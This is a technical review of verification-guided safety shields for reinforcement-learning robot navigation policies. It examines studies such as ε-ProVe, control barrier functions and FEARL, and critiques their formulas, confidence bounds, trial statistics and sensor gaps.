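| Mapless navigation (other 3) | 4.5–4.6 | 1–3% | 1.5–1.8 |

The method saves substantial computing time for most policies, but the networks alone take very little time to run. A Particle World network has 484 weights and biases, so even 40 times its computing time may be short enough for a robot that makes a few decisions per second. The method is more useful when the shield has to solve a hard problem at each step.

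The guarantee has two gaps. For mapless navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou step to save time, so sampling is the only evidence that the boxes are safe. They also typically used a violation margin, as in the TurtleBot study, so the policy may score a forbidden action slightly above the allowed ones inside a certified box, where the shield is off.

### What the shield achieves without a verified network

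When the robot's input lies in a box that the verifier has correctly certified, the policy's action obeys every rule, so an always-on shield would leave it unchanged. The guided shield therefore produces the same behavior as the always-on shield. If the certificate is wrong somewhere, the guided shield lets through an action that the always-on shield would have replaced. Certification can save computing time and show in advance where the shield might intervene, but it can't prevent a collision that the always-on shield would have allowed.

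In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a shield can do without a certified region. Their shield predicts the robot's next position and limits each movement to the free distance that the lidar measures in that direction. They applied it to five simulated navigation policies, including one that could not detect obstacles because they had removed its lidar input, although the shield still received it.

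| Shield on the policy without lidar | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision rules and a rule against repeating actions | 47% | 1% |
| Both, choosing the allowed action closest to the policy's | 69% | 1% |

With the collision rules alone, the robot avoided every obstacle but often moved back and forth until time ran out. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% of collisions to the lidar's limited view and say more beams would prevent them. The other four policies collided in 1% to 4% of runs without a shield and in none with one.

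A shield also needs an allowed action to fall back on, but rules that are each reasonable can together forbid every action. Kim and colleagues therefore check before deployment that for every possible observation, at least one action satisfies all the rules, a property they call realizability. Tests are a poor substitute for this check. In 500 episodes, one version of the rule against repetition never left the shield without an action, although the check showed that it could.

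### From unsafe regions to a control barrier function

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, correct the policy's speed and turning rate instead of switching to a different action. They use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the robot's state x is safe and negative when it is not. The controller must keep

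dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to approach more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not move outward at all. For navigation, the function is

h = (distance to the obstacle)² − d²,

where d is the distance the robot must keep.

For example, let d be 0.3 m and α(h) equal h, with time in seconds. A robot driving straight at an obstacle D meters away at speed v reduces h at a rate of 2Dv, so the condition becomes

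v ≤ (D² − 0.09) / (2D).

This allows 0.455 m/s at a distance of 1 m, 0.16 m/s at 0.5 m and 0 m/s at 0.3 m. If the policy outputs 0.2 m/s at 0.5 m, the controller reduces it to 0.16 m/s. In general, the controller solves a small optimization problem at each step to find the smallest change in speed and turning rate that satisfies the inequality.

Verification comes in through d. The researchers record the inputs that lead to collisions during training and later define a safety property around each one. ε-ProVe then lists the regions in which the policy chooses an unsafe action. The centers of these regions enter the formula

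d = max(σ, (distance to the center of an unsafe region)²),

where σ is a fixed safety distance chosen to suit the sensor.

As printed, this formula can't be quite right, because it compares a length with a squared length and makes the required distance larger as the robot moves away from an unsafe region. A robot 2 m from the center of such a region would have to stay 4 m from every obstacle. The inequality for the TurtleBot3 also treats turning as sideways movement, which the robot's equations of motion do not include. With an obstacle ahead and to the left, a right turn would count as moving away even while the robot drove closer. The software may handle both points correctly, but the published derivation does not guarantee that the robot stays safe.

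Even a correct barrier would depend on the model of the robot. Marzari and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

### The TurtleBot3 trials

In simulation, Marzari and colleagues added the barrier to policies from three training methods and evaluated them over 100 trajectories. With the barrier, all the policies reached the target more often and none collided. The researchers then ran the three best Lagrangian PPO policies on a real TurtleBot3.

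| | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 72.7% | 24.9% |
| Policy with barrier | 100% | 0% |

The number of runs is unclear. The researchers describe the figures as averages from ten trajectories, which could mean ten runs in total or ten for each policy. Neither fits the percentages, because ten runs can only give multiples of 10%, and the closest possible collision rates with 30 runs are 23.3% and 26.7%.

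The difference matters because the evidence is weak with ten runs and fairly strong with 30. Zero collisions in ten runs give a 95% upper bound of 25.9% on the true collision rate, slightly above the policies' 24.9% collision rate without the barrier. Zero in 30 runs give a bound of 9.5%. A robot that collides in 24.9% of runs would complete ten runs without a collision about 6% of the time, and 30 runs about once in 5,000 attempts.

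Even with hundreds of runs, the trial would not measure what verification contributed. The value of d never falls below σ, so the barrier would keep the robot away from detected obstacles even if ε-ProVe had found no unsafe regions. A barrier with the fixed distance alone might have prevented every collision. The researchers did not test that version on the robot, and their simulations also compare only the complete method with the policy alone.

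### FEARL: a small safety network behind a foundation model

Foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, can interpret camera images and written instructions, but they are far too big for a complete verifier to check. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) work around this with FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), a system that divides the policy into two networks.

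The large network, or Controller, receives the image and the instruction and compresses them into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, or Safety module, has two hidden layers of 32 units. It receives the context vector along with simple sensor readings, such as lidar distances or the robot's position, and it chooses the action. A safety property has the form

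if the sensor readings lie in region R, the Safety module does not choose a forbidden action, whatever the context.

Because the context is bounded, the check can cover every vector the Controller could produce, including those from a misread image or instruction. The Controller itself needs no analysis, and replacing it doesn't change the kind of property to check. This is a clever way to give a large model a verifiable part, and it works for requirements that simple sensors can detect, such as avoiding walls. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover requirements such as not leaving a glass near the edge of a table.

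An extension of ε-ProVe covers all contexts and several properties at once. Its certificate is probabilistic. In simulation, it allows up to 0.5% of the certified volume to be unsafe, with a stated confidence of 99.99%. A shield operates outside the certified region.

The three tasks were a flat arena called Playground, indoor navigation with a wheeled Stretch 2 robot, and outdoor navigation with a four-legged Unitree GO2. The indoor task had two Controllers, one custom-built and one based on SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters.

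| Task | Certified volume | Verification time | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

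No violations occurred on any task with the shield. Corsi and colleagues also report little disruption to the policy, which is fair for three of the four versions, but with SmolVLA the shield eliminated violations in 2.7% of episodes and reduced the success rate by 12 percentage points.

Among the three navigation policies, larger certified volumes came with more replaced actions and a greater loss of success. The SmolVLA version ranked highest on all three measures and the custom indoor version lowest. This runs against the researchers' recommendation to enlarge the certified volume so that the shield has less room to interfere. Three policies are too few to establish a trend, though, and the researchers note that the number of replacements also depends on which inputs the robot meets.

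### Why certified volume can be high near no obstacle

Much of the certified volume consists of inputs to which no rule applies. The outdoor rules, for example, forbid driving forward or backward out of the workspace. They apply only within 2 m of an edge and only for half of the headings there, which comes to 25% of the input volume. Any policy is safe on the other 75%, because no action is forbidden there. The certified 82.7% could therefore include as little as 31% of the inputs where a rule applies. In Playground, by contrast, the rules apply to 36% of the volume, and at least 98% of that part is certified.

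The indoor figures are even less informative. Each of the five indoor rules applies when two or three lidar rays, which have a range of 3 m, read 0.2 m or less. If all the listed rays must be short, as the specification is written, the rules together cover less than 1% of the volume, so a policy that drove into every obstacle would still be safe on more than 99% of the inputs. The certified volumes of 78.9% and 91.2% could then include no inputs near obstacles. If one short ray is enough to trigger a rule, the rules cover 53% of the volume, and at least 60% of that part is certified for the custom version.

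The indoor rules also fail the realizability requirement. They forbid turning left or driving forward when an obstacle is close on the left, and turning right or driving forward when one is close on the right. These are the robot's only actions, so when obstacles are close on both sides, the shield has no safe action to choose.

### Bounds that depend on where the robot goes

Corsi and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

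violation rate ≤ ρ × D × certified volume.

Here ρ is the allowed unsafe share, 0.5%, and D is the maximum occupancy density, which measures how much more often the robot meets its most common inputs than it would under uniform sampling. D is the factor c from the comparison of violation rates with collisions.

For the custom indoor policy, ρ times the certified volume is 0.39%, so the bound exceeds 100% once D is above 253. The Safety module has 23 inputs in this task, and D would be about 300 if each input were spread evenly over 78% of its range. In practice D is infinite, because part of the context encodes which of three targets the robot should reach. Those inputs take only a few discrete values, which have no volume, so the bound is vacuous.

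A related bound limits how much reward the shield can cost:

loss ≤ T × D × uncertified volume × maximum return.

An indoor episode has up to T = 500 steps, and its return ranges from about −5 to about 1, so the loss cannot exceed about 6 points. Since D is at least 1, the bound on the loss is at least 500 × 0.211, or about 105 points. Corsi and colleagues cite this bound to explain the small losses in their experiments, but it is too loose to rule out any loss that could occur.

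### Eighteen episodes on a real Stretch robot

The physical trial used a version of the indoor task without the overhead image. The Controller received a written instruction, a tracking system supplied the robot's position, and the lidar supplied 11 distances. ε-ProVe certified 77.1% of the input volume. The researchers ran the policy without retraining it in a 2.5 by 1.8 m space.

With the shield, the robot reached its target in 61.1% of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the shield, the success rate was the same and the collision rate was 27.8%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of episodes if there were 18 in each condition:

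| | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 11 | 11 |
| Collided | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 2 |

With the shield, episodes that would have ended in a collision seem to have ended with the robot not reaching its goal instead. That change is worthwhile, and it matches what Kim and colleagues saw in simulation with collision rules alone.

The evidence that the shield helped is moderate. If it had made no difference, five collisions spread at random over 36 episodes would all fall in the same group about 4.5% of the time. The two collision rates are much less certain. The true rate could be as high as 15.3% with the shield, and anywhere from about 10% to 53% without it.

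The trial provides no evidence that verification helped, because the network and its certificate were the same in both conditions and the collisions stopped when the researchers turned on the shield. They did not test keeping the shield always on, which should have been at least as safe. That would also have been easy, because checking five rules about 11 distances takes a handful of comparisons, probably fewer than searching a list of certified boxes.

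The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps on the real robot, compared with about 0.1% and 1.1% in the two simulated indoor versions. Corsi and colleagues call this consistent with the 22.9% of the input space's volume that was uncertified. However, almost any intervention rate would be consistent with that figure, because a robot can spend most of its time in a small part of the input space.

### The stated confidence of the hardware certificate

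For the physical robot, the researchers reduced the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100 to make verification faster. They state that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe, with 97.6% confidence. The formula that Marzari and colleagues derived for ε-ProVe gives a much lower confidence. For a single box, it is

1 − 0.995^100 = 39%.

The confidence that all boxes meet the limit is lower still when there are several, falling to 16% with only two. Reaching 97.6% confidence for one box would take 745 samples. With 100 samples, there is 97.6% confidence that no more than 3.7% of one box is unsafe. The simulated certificates don't have this problem, because 3,500 samples are enough for 99.99% confidence in about 4,000 boxes.

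The indoor rules cover only a small region, which makes the shortfall worse. If all the listed rays must be short, 100 random inputs from the full range would miss every rule's region more than a third of the time. ε-ProVe could then accept a box without testing any input on which the policy could fail.

### What the lidar leaves out

Corsi and colleagues say that the shield preserves safety as long as the sensors are properly calibrated. Calibration would not be enough, because some of the danger comes from how the software processes the readings. When a ray returns no valid distance, the software records the maximum, 3 m. Both the Safety module and the shield can therefore process a reflective surface as open space, as the F1/10 car did.

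The software also averages the last three to five scans, taken about ten times per second. Averaging five scans delays the reading by about 0.2 seconds. At the simulated top speed of 0.25 m/s, the robot travels 5 cm in that time, so a rule meant to apply at 0.2 m would first apply at 0.15 m.

The shield's rules can miss thin obstacles even when every reading is correct and current. A chair leg can stand between two rays, as it could with the TurtleBot. A leg directly in front of the robot may shorten only the central ray, but the rule against driving forward lists three rays. If all three must be short for the rule to apply, the shield would let the robot drive into the leg.
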